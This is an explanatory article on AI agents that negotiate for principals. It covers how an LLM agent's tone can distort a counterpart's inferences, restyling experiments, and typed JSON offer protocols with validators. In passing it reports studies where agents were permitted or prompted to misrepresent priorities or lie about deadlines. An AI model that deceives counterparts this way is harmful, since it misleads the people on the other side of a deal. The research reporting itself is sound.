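# Structured offer protocols: separating a principal's commitments from an AI agent's conversational wording

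## What a negotiating agent's message carries

In automated negotiation, software bargains on behalf of people or firms. For a long time, it mostly did so without ordinary language. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems that preceded large language models as working in structured settings with predefined measures of value. An agent that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) can write to the other side in prose. Each agent can then also draw information from how the other writes.

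Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the arrangement with real goods. Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and in what style their agent should bargain. Each interview became a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack channels, and nobody could step in once the bargaining began. In the run whose trades the employees carried out, the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000.

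Each employee in that market was a *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an agent negotiates. The *counterpart* is the agent on the other side, which acts for a different principal. The *reading agent* is whichever of the two receives a message and infers from it what the sender's principal wants. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe two separate channels. In one, the principal briefs the agent with private facts, limits and instructions. In the other, the agent talks to the other side, which never sees the briefing and must guess its contents from the agent's messages.

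### The clinic and the monitors

For example, a clinic is buying 40 monitors from a manufacturer, and the two are negotiating price, delivery time and warranty. Each matter under negotiation is called an *issue*. The clinic cares most about delivery time.

Researchers commonly write such preferences as a private weighted sum, as *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) does. A package *x* fixes a term for every issue, and its worth to the clinic is

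U(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + w₃v₃(x₃),

where each v scores how good the term is for the clinic and each w is the weight of that issue. The clinic's largest weight sits on delivery. Its *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept before walking away, which in this notation is a floor r: the clinic should refuse any package with U(x) below r. If price were the only open issue, r would come down to a single number, the highest price the clinic would pay. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, built test negotiations of this kind with five issues and five possible levels for each, which makes 3,125 packages. They set each side's floor at 30 percent of the most it could get.

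The manufacturer's agent does not see the weights or the floor, and it would benefit from knowing them. If it knew that the clinic cared most about speed, it could offer fast delivery in return for a higher price, and both sides might be better off.

Now the clinic's agent asks for two-week delivery. In one version it writes, "Would two weeks be possible?" In the other it writes, "Two weeks. That is what we need." The clinic wants the monitors equally soon in both versions, but the *tone* of the message text differs. The message text is the free prose that an agent sends, and its tone is its manner (warm, curt, assertive, accommodating), as distinct from what it claims.

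Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads the courteous version, concludes that the clinic would accept a later date, and offers five weeks with a small discount. It has made a *style-based misinference*, a wrong belief about a principal's preferences or limits based on its agent's tone. The offer saves the clinic money, but the clinic cares more about speed. The manufacturer may have missed the higher price the clinic would have paid for a faster delivery.

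The word "need" in the curt line is partly a claim and partly a way of sounding firm. Taken literally, it asserts something that the question does not, but people in business also say "need" about things they would merely like. Such words are common in prose, which makes it hard to remove a sentence's tone without changing anything else.

### Four contents of one message

Suppose the clinic's agent sends a fuller message: "Thank you so much for getting back to us. If you can deliver in two weeks at the price you quoted, we will take all 40. Delivery matters more to us than the length of the warranty. Another supplier has offered us three weeks."

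The second sentence proposes a *commitment*, a publicly recorded obligation of one party to another, usually conditional on some event. If the manufacturer accepts and the parties record the acceptance, the clinic must buy the monitors if they arrive in time. The manufacturer can rely on this without judging the clinic's state of mind. It needs to know only that the agent had the authority to make the promise and that someone will enforce it.

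The sentence about the warranty states a preference. It is true or false, but the manufacturer cannot inspect the clinic's priorities, and the clinic's agent may have reason to distort them. Li and colleagues allowed for this in some of their negotiations by giving instructions that expressly permitted an agent to misrepresent what it wanted. The remark about the other supplier is a factual claim about the world outside the negotiation, and the manufacturer can ask to see the quotation.

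The last thing the message carries is its manner, meaning the thanks at the start and the polite phrasing throughout. Manner asserts nothing about the terms, so it cannot be false and nobody can hold the clinic to it afterwards. The agent reading the message can still draw conclusions from it, and those conclusions are harder to correct than a belief about the rival quotation.

The sample message gives each kind of content its own sentence, but ordinary prose runs them together. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price in free dialogue may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market price, and that the text often leaves it unclear which. "Would two weeks be possible?" is similarly ambiguous. It asks about the manufacturer's capacity and probably also expresses a preference, but it commits the clinic to nothing. An agent reading it can learn very little about how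 much the clinic cares about delivery.

### Why an agent's manner is weak evidence

When a purchasing manager writes her own emails, the person who wants something from the supplier also chooses the wording. If she is usually pleasant but turns curt about delivery, the change is evidence that delivery is urgent, because she is more likely to write softly when she can wait than when she can't.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. The odds that the buyer is flexible, after a courteous message, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio

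P(courteous | flexible) / P(courteous | firm).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier starts at even odds that a buyer is flexible about the delivery date, and thinks that a flexible human buyer writes courteously 80 percent of the time and a firm one 40 percent. A courteous message is then twice as likely to come from a flexible buyer, so it raises the probability that the buyer is flexible from 50 to 67 percent. If a language model writes the messages and is courteous 95 percent of the time whether the buyer is flexible or firm, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent. A reading agent that applies the human ratio of 2 to the model's text will be 17 points too confident that it can push back the delivery date.

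The case against reading tone rests on the fact that a model's manner has several causes unconnected with the principal's wishes. The most general is the model's training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced the overconfident wording of language models to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers shape what the model produces. These people were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Bergemann and colleagues argue that earlier training rewards fluency and agreeableness, which suit a chat assistant better than a negotiator.

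Models from different companies also bargain differently. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Google's Gemini consistently extracted more than the theoretical benchmark predicted, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, as a seller, tended to respond passively by quoting its costs plus a margin. Two clinics with identical needs could therefore seem like a hard buyer and a soft one because they chose different software suppliers.

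An agent's wording also depends on its prompt. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the agents met in about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions. The researchers had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and compared the scores with the transcripts. Warmth correlated at 0.67 with expressions of gratitude in the messages. Warm agents also used the subjunctive more often, while dominant agents used fewer subjunctives and fewer hedges. A line about warmth in the prompt tends to produce sentences like "Would two weeks be possible?", and the clinic may not have written that line, since a procurement platform could well give every client's agent the same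 house style.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) treat warmth and dominance as settings that a designer chooses, for instance 50 out of 100 on each. They warn that the warmth an agent displays need not reflect a stable disposition like a human negotiator's, and that the same setting may produce different behavior in different models.

Rowan, an Anthropic employee, asked for an agent that would talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. When it was looking for a bicycle, the agent announced a "Weary Cowboy's Last Hope" and complained of holes in its boots. A seller's agent that believed this would have taken Rowan for a desperate buyer and held out for its full $75 asking price. The cowboy countered with $55, and the two agents settled at $65. The same agent was just as mournful when it was selling a toy dog. If an agent's manner stays the same whether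 its principal is buying or selling, it gives little evidence of how much the principal wants either deal.

The language of the conversation also affects how confident an agent sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o the same 7,494 questions in five languages and prompted it to express its confidence in words. In Japanese, 59 percent of those expressions were weak, such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80 percent were strong, compared with 42 percent in English. These differences broadly matched what linguists have documented about each language's speakers. Politeness may follow local habits less closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems with mostly English training data tend to fall back on the direct manner of English speakers, even where local etiquette calls for something else. In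 both cases, when a reading agent compares messages from a Japanese buyer's agent and a German one, some of the difference in wording comes from the languages themselves.

The language agents bargain in can affect their offers as well as their tone. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept the rules and incentives of three bargaining games fixed and told the agents to bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, with English as the comparison. In a game where one agent proposes how to divide a pot of about 100 units, opening offers averaged 38.0 in Punjabi and 43.3 in English. Acceptance fell from 93.1 percent in English to 84.4 percent in Gujarati. In a buying-and-selling game, the division of the gains did not differ significantly between languages. The models were old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two small Claude models), and I don't expect the exact figures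 to hold for current systems. Because the offers themselves differed in Punjabi, an agent that read only the numbers would still have been affected.

### Two kinds of remedy, and what tone can still tell

One kind of remedy has agents send offers, limits, preferences and commitments in explicit fields that software can check. The other changes how the receiving agent interprets messages, so that polite or curt wording shifts its beliefs about the principal only as much as the evidence warrants.

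The evidence probably warrants some inference about a principal from an agent's messages. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, then matched the agents with different opponents. The outcomes varied systematically with the identity and characteristics of the people who had written the instructions. Principals therefore still influence a negotiation after delegating it, but this finding does not establish that the influence shows in the agent's tone.

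In *Project Deal*, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, so a buyer's agent would have had some reason to expect a higher price from a pushy seller. But a seller can state an asking price directly. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. This suggests that a buyer could have learned much of what a seller's tone might indicate from the asking price, though the study was a pilot among colleagues and did not test what agents inferred from the messages they read.

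Tone can also predict what the agent will do, as opposed to what its principal wants. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, warm agents reached more deals but claimed less for themselves in those deals. A manufacturer's agent might reasonably expect the courteous clinic agent to make concessions. But it would be wrong to conclude that the clinic is happy to wait, and an offer based on that conclusion would still put the delay where it hurts the clinic most.

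An agent's wording does sometimes reveal something true about its principal. One of the failures Li and Shi test for is what they call posture, in which an agent signals that its principal is keen, rushed or flexible without revealing any particular fact. In their example, an agent selling a used car tells the buyer that the owner seems "pretty motivated". Because the agent has read an accurate briefing, a buyer who dismissed the remark as mere style would be ignoring good information.

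The aim is therefore to give tone its correct weight, which will usually be small for text written by a language model. The earlier ratio may be 1.05 for such text, where it would have been 2 for a human correspondent. Reading agents do respond to tone, as a shift of 5.3 percentage points in Li and colleagues' restyled transcripts indicates, but a response is an error only to the extent that it gives tone more weight than it deserves.

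## How far tone changes what a reading agent infers

In most negotiations, wording and offers change together. A buyer who turns curt about delivery has often also stopped making concessions on the delivery date, so a supplier who becomes surer of the buyer's priorities could be responding to the tone or the offers. To measure the effect of tone alone, a researcher has to change the wording while keeping every offer the same.

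Tone can affect what a reading agent infers when software turns prose into evidence. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes an estimator that uses a language model to convert each utterance into a signal with a target, such as one issue or a comparison between two, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The estimator turns these signals into probabilities about what the other side wants, and uses them alongside evidence from the offers. The language model would probably extract a preference for early delivery from the clinic's "Two weeks. That is what we need," but it might extract nothing from "Would two weeks be possible?", though the clinic's priorities are the same. The current estimator treats all signals as broadly truthful. A later version could add a reliability setting that gives words less weight when they don't fit the offers.

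An ordinary language-model agent has no separate step like this to inspect, so researchers can only vary what it reads and compare its answers.

### The restyling test, step by step

A *restyling test* changes only the tone of a transcript, keeps every offer the same, and checks whether the reading agent's inferences change. Li and colleagues ran one on 40 generated negotiation scenarios with known right answers, covering job offers and supply contracts. Each side has a private table that divides 100 points among five issues. Two issues matter more to one side than to the other, so both can gain by trading them. The sides are opposed on a third issue and want the same outcome on a fourth, and the fifth carries little weight. The two sides never have the same top priority.

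Two language-model agents then negotiate. On every turn, an agent returns a message, a complete package that sets a level for each issue, and a decision on whether to accept the other side's standing proposal. The researchers ran each scenario four times, swapping which of two model families played which side and changing whether the agents were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, for a total of 160 negotiations. They then froze the transcripts so that later steps could not change what either side had said or offered.

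Next, a rewriting pass produces an assertive and an accommodating version of the counterpart's messages. The instructions require it to keep every claim, mention of an issue, number and position. The software stores the packages as structured data, which never goes through the rewriter, and prints them identically in both versions. It also compares the numbers in the rewritten prose with the originals.

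Finally, a reader gets one version of the transcript, the public list of issues and its own private table. It must name the counterpart's top priority, rank all five issues, estimate their weights, identify any issue on which the two sides agree, estimate the counterpart's reservation value and state its confidence. In the monitor negotiation, every reader would see the clinic propose two-week delivery at the same price and with the same warranty, but some would see a courteous message beside the offer and others a curt one. If readers of the curt version ranked delivery first more often, the rewriting would have to be the cause.

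Each negotiation has two seats, so every version of the test yields 320 readings. Li and colleagues used nine versions, some of which changed something other than tone, and a single model produced all 2,880 readings.

### What the rewording changed

These results are for the eight versions that asked about the counterpart's preferences. The error in the reservation value is in points on a 100-point scale.

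| What the reader had | Named the top priority correctly | Average error in reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 51.2% | 22.9 |
| Assertive wording | 52.5% | 23.3 |
| Accommodating wording | 47.2% | 22.8 |
| Original wording, counterpart described as senior | 52.8% | 23.4 |
| Original wording, counterpart described as junior | 52.8% | 22.3 |
| Outside reader with an ordinary table | 53.8% | 22.7 |
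| Outside reader with the counterpart's own weights | 66.6% | 22.2 |
| Outside reader with inverse weights | 51.6% | 22.3 |

The readers learned something in every version, since they were right more often than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five issues. They were right 5.3 percentage points more often with assertive wording than with accommodating wording (95 percent interval, 1.9 to 9.1), and their full rankings were also slightly more accurate.

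Most of the gap comes from the accommodating wording. Accuracy was 4.0 points lower with it than with the original wording, while assertive wording raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues give no interval for either comparison, so the split is uncertain. It would make sense if a very obliging message made a real priority harder to spot. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that a firmer restatement of the same position reads as a clearer signal.

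They also argue that tone affects how clear a priority seems without changing what the reader takes the priority to be. That can't be quite right, because accuracy on the top priority can fall only if the reader names a different issue in some of the transcripts.

Tone did not clearly change the reader's estimate of the counterpart's reservation value, which differed by 0.43 points between the two tones, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.87. The reader estimated this value poorly under either tone, with an average error of about 23 points, so even a difference at the top of that interval would be tiny by comparison. The estimate did rise by 1.10 points, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.44, when Li and colleagues described the counterpart as senior, although seniority was irrelevant to the reservation value.

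Some of the 5.3 points may come from rewrites that changed the content as well as the tone. The automatic check covers numbers, so it would not catch a change from "we would like" to "we need", which is a stronger claim as well as a firmer tone. The researchers also did not correct their intervals for multiple comparisons, and a second reader model might give a different figure. I think the result is decent evidence that tone has some effect on this reader, but weak evidence of the effect's size in general.

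### How many readings changed

The 5.3-point gap in accuracy can understate how many readings tone changed, because it is only the net change in correct readings. About 168 of 320 readings were correct with assertive wording and 151 with accommodating wording, a difference of 17. If the accommodating version turned 47 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the difference would still be 17, but tone would have changed 77 readings. The reader might also switch from one wrong issue to another, which would not affect accuracy.

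Let *a* be the share of readings that are right only with assertive wording, *b* the share that are right only with accommodating wording, and *c* the share that are wrong in both but name different issues. Then

accuracy gap = a − b,

share of readings that changed = a + b + c.

The share of answers that changed is never smaller than the gap in accuracy, so 5.3 percent is a lower bound. The accuracy figures alone set almost no upper limit. The 168 correct readings and the 151 correct readings could in principle come from entirely different transcripts, in which case every answer would have changed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the true share could easily be two or three times the gap.

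A direct test would count how often the reader's answers differ between the two versions of each transcript. It would need a control in which the reader answers the same version twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. The difference between the two rates would be the effect of tone.

### What the readers could still see

The reading agent could see the structured packages in every version of the test. If a clinic asks for two weeks in every package but concedes on the warranty, the agent can infer without the prose that the two weeks matter more to the clinic than the warranty does. The 5.3 points therefore measure the effect of tone when structured offers are also visible, not its effect on an agent that has only prose.

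Bayes' rule suggests why the two could differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader treats curt wording about delivery as 1.5 times as likely from a buyer who puts delivery first as from one who doesn't. If the reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the buyer puts delivery first, the curt wording raises that estimate to 60 percent. If the offers have already raised it to 90 percent, the same wording raises it only to about 93 percent. The reader gives tone the same weight in both cases, but tone changes the estimate less when the offers have already made the reader confident.

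The effect is probably larger in pure prose, though Li and colleagues did not test this. It would be hard to test because, when an offer exists only as a sentence, softening its wording can also turn a firm offer into a tentative one, so the offers are no longer fixed. Their figure is best taken as an estimate of the misinference that remains after agents adopt structured offers. It doesn't measure how much the structure removed.

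### Readers also project their own preferences

The largest effect in the study came from the reader's own private table, not the counterpart's messages. Li and colleagues gave identical transcripts to outside readers who had a stake of their own in deals of the same kind. In one version the reader's table matched the counterpart's true weights, and in the other it was the inverse. They used outsiders because a negotiator given a new table would have found its own recorded moves inconsistent with it. A reader that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers in both versions, but accuracy was 66.6 percent with matching tables and 51.6 percent with inverse ones, a gap of 15.0 points with an interval from 10.9 to 19.1.

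The readers with matching tables did better because they could reach the right answer by assuming that the counterpart wanted what they wanted, which psychologists call egocentric projection, and not because they were more perceptive. The gap was between 13.8 and 17.5 points whichever model family wrote the messages and whichever seat the counterpart occupied, so it did not depend on one model's writing style.

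Li and colleagues describe the tone effect as roughly a third of the effect of replacing all of a reader's interests. I would not put much weight on the ratio, because replacing all of those interests is a drastic change, while rewriting in a more accommodating tone may be a mild one. A harsher rewrite could have produced a bigger tone effect. Both figures are also differences in accuracy, so they may understate how many answers changed.

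Still, changing a message's tone may not prevent projection, in which an agent assumes that its counterpart shares its priorities. If the manufacturer's agent cares most about keeping the warranty short, it may assume that the clinic also cares most about the warranty, even when the message it reads is neutral. The researchers propose asking the reading agent for a hypothesis about the counterpart before it sees its own table, but they have not tested this.

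The reader's stated confidence would not help identify its mistakes, since it averaged 0.537 when the inferred top priority was right and 0.520 when it was wrong. Negotiators did no better than outsiders who read the same transcript.

### Why deals are a poor measure of what an agent inferred

A company that uses a negotiating agent probably cares more about its deals than about the agent's answers to a questionnaire. An agent can understand the other side and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents with information about the other side's preferences often identified its priorities early and explicitly. The information modestly improved the two sides' combined result but did not reliably benefit the agent that had it.

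Li and colleagues also found a weak connection between how accurately agents read each other's preferences and how good their deals were. Their agents reached agreement in 96.2 percent of negotiations, but the average deal left 20.5 percent of the available joint value unclaimed. The loss was 20.0 percent in the half of negotiations where agents read each other more accurately and 21.3 percent in the other half. A mistake caused by tone could therefore have little effect on the deal, and a worse deal need not come from a mistake about preferences.

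Effects are larger in studies that change how agents behave and then record the outcome, but these studies change the offers as well as the tone.

### Warm and ruthless agents in competition

The fuller account of Vaccaro and colleagues' competition covers 180,098 negotiations between agents designed by 278 people. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of several settings, including a chair sale, a rental contract and a job contract. The researchers compared each agent's results with the warmth and dominance scores of its prompt.

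Warm agents got weaker terms but reached enough extra deals to earn more across all negotiations. Dominant agents earned more within the deals that closed. For negotiations over several issues, estimates from the earlier, smaller analysis imply that an agent whose prompt had a warmth score of 0 would reach a deal about 57 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for a score of 100. Once a deal closed, the warmer agent would have earned about 61 points fewer out of roughly 1,800. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in points.

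The participants chose their own prompts, and a prompt that sets a tone usually sets a strategy too. "Mr. Nice Guy", a prompt that scored 95 for warmth, tells the agent to thank its counterpart constantly, but also to propose an elaborate side arrangement and then offer $0 for a table. "The Art of the Deal", which scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, tells the agent to open with extreme demands, lie about deadlines and issue ultimatums.

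Other agents routinely walked away from the ruthless negotiator, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). They may have taken its aggression as a sign that its principal would never accept reasonable terms. They may equally have declined an extreme demand without forming any belief about the principal's wishes. The deal rate would be the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is right.

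Assigning warmth and dominance at random, as Vaccaro and Curhan propose, would remove the influence of who wrote which prompt. The offers could still differ, because an agent with a more dominant persona can also be expected to demand more. A negotiator can also respond sensibly to tone without drawing a false inference from it. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment with people in which expressing anger won concessions only when the other side had poor alternatives. Buyers with no other supplier may give way to an angry one because losing the deal would leave them much worse off.

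### Angry buyers and happy buyers

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave the buyer and the seller each one of six emotional conditions (neutral, anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness) and ran all 36 combinations. The agents haggled over 350 consumer products, three times for each combination and each of two budgets. The study used five models, all now old, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each model bargained only against itself.

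Happy buyers reached a deal 28.91 percent of the time, neutral buyers 15.33 percent and angry buyers 0.39 percent. These rates are low partly because one of the two budgets was below the seller's cost, so half of the negotiations should have failed. But happy buyers got smaller discounts than fearful buyers, averaging 10.1 percent off the retail price compared with 17.4 percent.

These differences are much larger than 5.3 points, but they mostly describe the agent that had the emotion. The buyer decides whether to accept, reject or continue, and angry buyers rejected the deal in 87 percent of their negotiations. The seller could have understood an angry buyer perfectly and still failed to get a deal.

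The prompts also included advice on how to bargain. For anger, the instruction was to respond firmly, resist aggressive discount requests and reinforce value. Luca and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the emotion label and got similar deal rates, so the extra instructions cannot be the whole explanation. The repeated experiment still does not separate tone from conduct, because a model told only to be angry can both write angrily and refuse more offers.

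Sellers' concessions come closer to showing how one agent responds to another's manner. Sellers lowered their price by 12.7 percent of the retail price per round against angry buyers and by 4.5 percent against happy ones. They may have read anger as evidence of a low limit, but much of the difference comes from the length of the negotiations. The measure divides the total concession by the number of rounds, and negotiations averaged about 6 rounds with angry buyers and nearly 14 with happy ones. The same total concession would therefore look more than twice as steep with angry buyers, regardless of what the buyers offered or what the sellers believed.

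### The same persona in English and Korean

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) recorded offers separately from wording, which makes their study more informative about where behaviour diverged. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargained in English or Korean over 12 second-hand items and rentals. On each turn, an agent returned an utterance, an action such as a counter-offer, and a price if one applied. The buyer was cooperative, neutral or headstrong, and the seller either had no urgency or needed cash quickly. The researchers ran every combination three times per item and kept 430 valid negotiations.

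Buyers reached a deal in 52.5 percent of negotiations in English and 77.3 percent in Korean, a difference of 24.8 points with an interval from 15.7 to 34.7. Cooperative buyers almost always reached a deal in either language. The rate for neutral buyers was 25.0 percent in English and 73.6 percent in Korean, and for headstrong buyers it was 34.0 and 59.7 percent. Many neutral buyers in English treated their private target price as a hard limit and left, which partly explains their low rate, so the size of the gap may be specific to these prompts.

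Buyers' opening offers were almost the same in the two languages, but Korean-language sellers later conceded more than English-language sellers, by about 35 percent of the distance between the two sides' private targets. A separate model labelled the politeness of each turn. By its labels, sellers softened potentially unwelcome acts, such as rejecting an offer, 11.7 percent of the time in Korean and 3.6 percent of the time in English.

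Buyers in Korean also conceded slightly less, but this doesn't show that softer wording persuaded them that the seller was flexible. The sellers really were more flexible and lowered their prices, so even a buyer that ignored every polite phrase would have had a good reason to hold out.

The paper's abstract presents the politeness results as the reason for the gap, but according to the body, the labels do not establish a mechanism. I think the body is right. Both agents always used the same language, so the study cannot show whether the change began with the buyer or the seller. The persona instructions were also in that language, and the Korean for "headstrong" may be a weaker or stronger instruction than the English. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, agreement was again higher in Korean, by 13.9 points, but the interval ran from 0.0 to 28.7.

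Pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, as they suggest, would help show where the change occurs, but offers could still vary with the language.

### Holding the offers fixed while measuring behaviour

Jeong (2017) compared warm and tough negotiating messages with the same offer amount. The tough ones contained more contradiction and more bare commands, while the warm ones contained more greetings, thanks, indirect requests and qualifying language. Jeong measured only the wording, so the results describe how people express warmth and toughness, not what a recipient would conclude about the writer's limits.

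A study of AI agents could combine this control with a measure of behaviour. The experimenter would pause a negotiation halfway through, restyle the counterpart's messages, leave the packages unchanged, and ask the reading agent for its next offer and its estimate of the counterpart's priorities. In the clinic's case, the experimenter would check whether the manufacturer proposes a later delivery date after the courteous version than after the curt one. Collecting both answers would also address a weakness that Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own test, where the beliefs a model reports may not be the ones that guide its moves.

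## Offers as typed messages

Suppose the clinic's agent writes, "We could perhaps manage $200 a monitor." Like any price in free prose, the $200 could be an offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market price. Tone affects which reading the manufacturer's agent chooses, because a hedged sentence sounds less like an offer than a blunt one. The manufacturer's agent can therefore misunderstand what the clinic has proposed before it considers what the clinic wants.

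A typed message prevents that first mistake. The sender has to declare what kind of message it is, such as an offer or an acceptance, and put the contents in named fields that both sides' software reads the same way. A price counts as offered only if it appears in the price field of an offer message.

### The parts of a structured offer

Suppose the manufacturer has offered 40 monitors at $190 each, with delivery in five weeks and a two-year warranty, and its software has labelled that offer M-1. With invented figures, the clinic's reply could look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

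```json
{
  "type": "counter_offer",
  "offer_id": "C-1",
  "from": "clinic",
  "to": "manufacturer",
  "replaces": "M-1",
  "terms": {
    "quantity": 40,
    "unit_price_usd": 200,
    "delivery_days": 14,
    "warranty_months": 24
  },
  "conditions": [
    {"event": "late_delivery", "price_cut_percent": 5}
  ],
  "expires_at": "2026-10-12T17:00:00Z",
  "status": "open"
}
```

The identifier, C-1, lets a later message refer to this exact package. The next two fields name the principals, although a name alone doesn't prove that the agent had authority to bind the clinic. The terms give one value for every issue. If the clinic left out the warranty, the manufacturer would have to guess whether the clinic accepted the last figure or didn't care.

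A condition ties a consequence to an event. Here the price falls by 5 percent if the monitors arrive late. The clinic's agent might instead have written in prose that a delay "would be really difficult for us", and the manufacturer would have had to judge how difficult from the wording. With the condition, the manufacturer knows that a delay would cost it $400 on an $8,000 order.

The manufacturer can rely on the offer until the expiry time, and the "replaces" field withdraws M-1. The sender can only set the status to "open". After that, the software on each side updates the status as messages arrive, so neither agent can declare on its own that the other has accepted.

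These fields work only if both sides define them the same way. The clinic and the manufacturer need to agree in advance whether "delivery_days" counts only working days, and whether the count starts at acceptance or at payment.

### From offer to outcome

An offer with a status behaves as a state machine, which has fixed lists of states and of events that move it from one state to another. This table shows how the possible events affect C-1.

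| Event | Effect on the offers | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic sends C-1 | M-1 goes from open to replaced, and C-1 is open | The manufacturer answers |
| The manufacturer accepts C-1 | C-1 goes from open to accepted | The bargaining ends in a deal |
| The manufacturer sends a counter-offer, M-2 | C-1 goes from open to replaced, and M-2 is open | The clinic answers |
| The manufacturer rejects C-1 | C-1 goes from open to rejected | Either side makes a new offer or leaves |
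| The deadline passes | C-1 goes from open to expired | The clinic may make a new offer |

An acceptance contains the offer's identifier, C-1, and no terms. The manufacturer therefore can't accept the offer and change the delivery date in the same message, as a person might by writing, "Wonderful, three weeks it is!" That sentence sounds like an acceptance but is a counter-offer. To change the date, the manufacturer has to send a counter-offer, M-2.

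Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that software can easily miss an agreement written in prose. They had two copies of a small Llama model divide goods in free conversation 30 times. Their program, which looked for the word "ACCEPT" in a set position, counted 27 agreements. They read the other three transcripts and found real agreements in two. In one, an agent had described the "agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word, and in the other it had put the word on the wrong line. In the third transcript, an agent had attached "ACCEPT" to its own new proposal. An earlier run with a buggier program had given an agreement rate of only 70 percent. With typed messages, software would have registered the two missed agreements and could have refused the message in the third transcript, because only the recipient of an offer can accept it.

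Expiry is harder to get right than it looks in the table. If the manufacturer accepts at 16:59 and the message arrives at 17:01, the protocol needs a rule about whose clock counts. The deadline must also leave the buyer enough time to compare offers. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) describes a prototype in which a retailer's agent bargains for 100 tents with three suppliers at once. The prototype waits for every supplier's final answer, because taking the first acceptable offer would reward the fastest supplier. In its standard run, this let the buyer choose a price of $91.68 over one of $92.24. The buyer could not have chosen an offer that expired before the last supplier answered.

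### What a validator can check

A validator is software that checks a message against the agreed rules before anyone acts on it. The simplest checks need only the message itself, such as whether C-1 has every required field, whether the quantity is a whole number and whether the expiry time is in the future. Other checks need the history of the negotiation, such as whether it is the sender's turn and whether the offer being accepted is still open. In the MACH Alliance prototype, both companies run the same rules, so if an agent tries to counter after a deal has closed, its own software rejects the message, and the recipient's software would too.

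The prototype also stops agents from bidding against themselves. If a supplier has asked for $90, the buyer's agent shouldn't offer $92, even if its principal would pay $94. This check uses only the two offers, which are public, but the $94 ceiling is private, so only the buyer's own software can check an offer against it.

A validator can't check whether the manufacturer can deliver in 14 days, whether C-1 is a sensible offer for a clinic that needs monitors, or whether an offer is honest. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. The item was worth 90 to the top bidder. In that role, one model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while the other did so once and otherwise bid anything from 75 to 100. A validator that checks only form would accept a bid of 75 as readily as a bid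 of 90, since both are well-formed.

A validator also cannot judge the prose beside an offer. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that theirs would miss manipulation in natural language that does not change the checked fields. The courteous and curt versions of the clinic's request would both pass with 14 in the delivery field.

### Separate tools for offers and talk

Bergemann and colleagues built a market in which an agent acts through tool calls, short commands that the language model writes and a simulator carries out. An agent proposes a price with `make_offer`, accepts or rejects one with `respond_to_offer`, and writes prose with `send_message`. Another tool looks up past market prices. The tools therefore separate the three meanings that a price can have in prose. Agents can still mention any price in a message, but the simulator treats a price as an offer only if it comes through `make_offer`.

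The seller posts a list price, the buyer replies, and they take turns for up to ten rounds, with at most three tool calls per turn. The tournament used o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all of which are now old. Each of the five models bought from and sold to every model, including itself, making 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations. In 400 of the listings, the buyer's maximum was at least as high as the seller's minimum. In the other 200, no price could suit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal.

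Because every offer and acceptance was a separate record, the simulator could score the results without anyone interpreting a conversation. If *b* is the most the buyer would pay, *s* the least the seller would take and *p* the agreed price, then

buyer's share of the gain = (b − p) / (b − s).

If the buyer will pay at most $100, the seller will accept no less than $60, and they agree on $70, the buyer gets 75 percent of the gain and the seller gets the rest.

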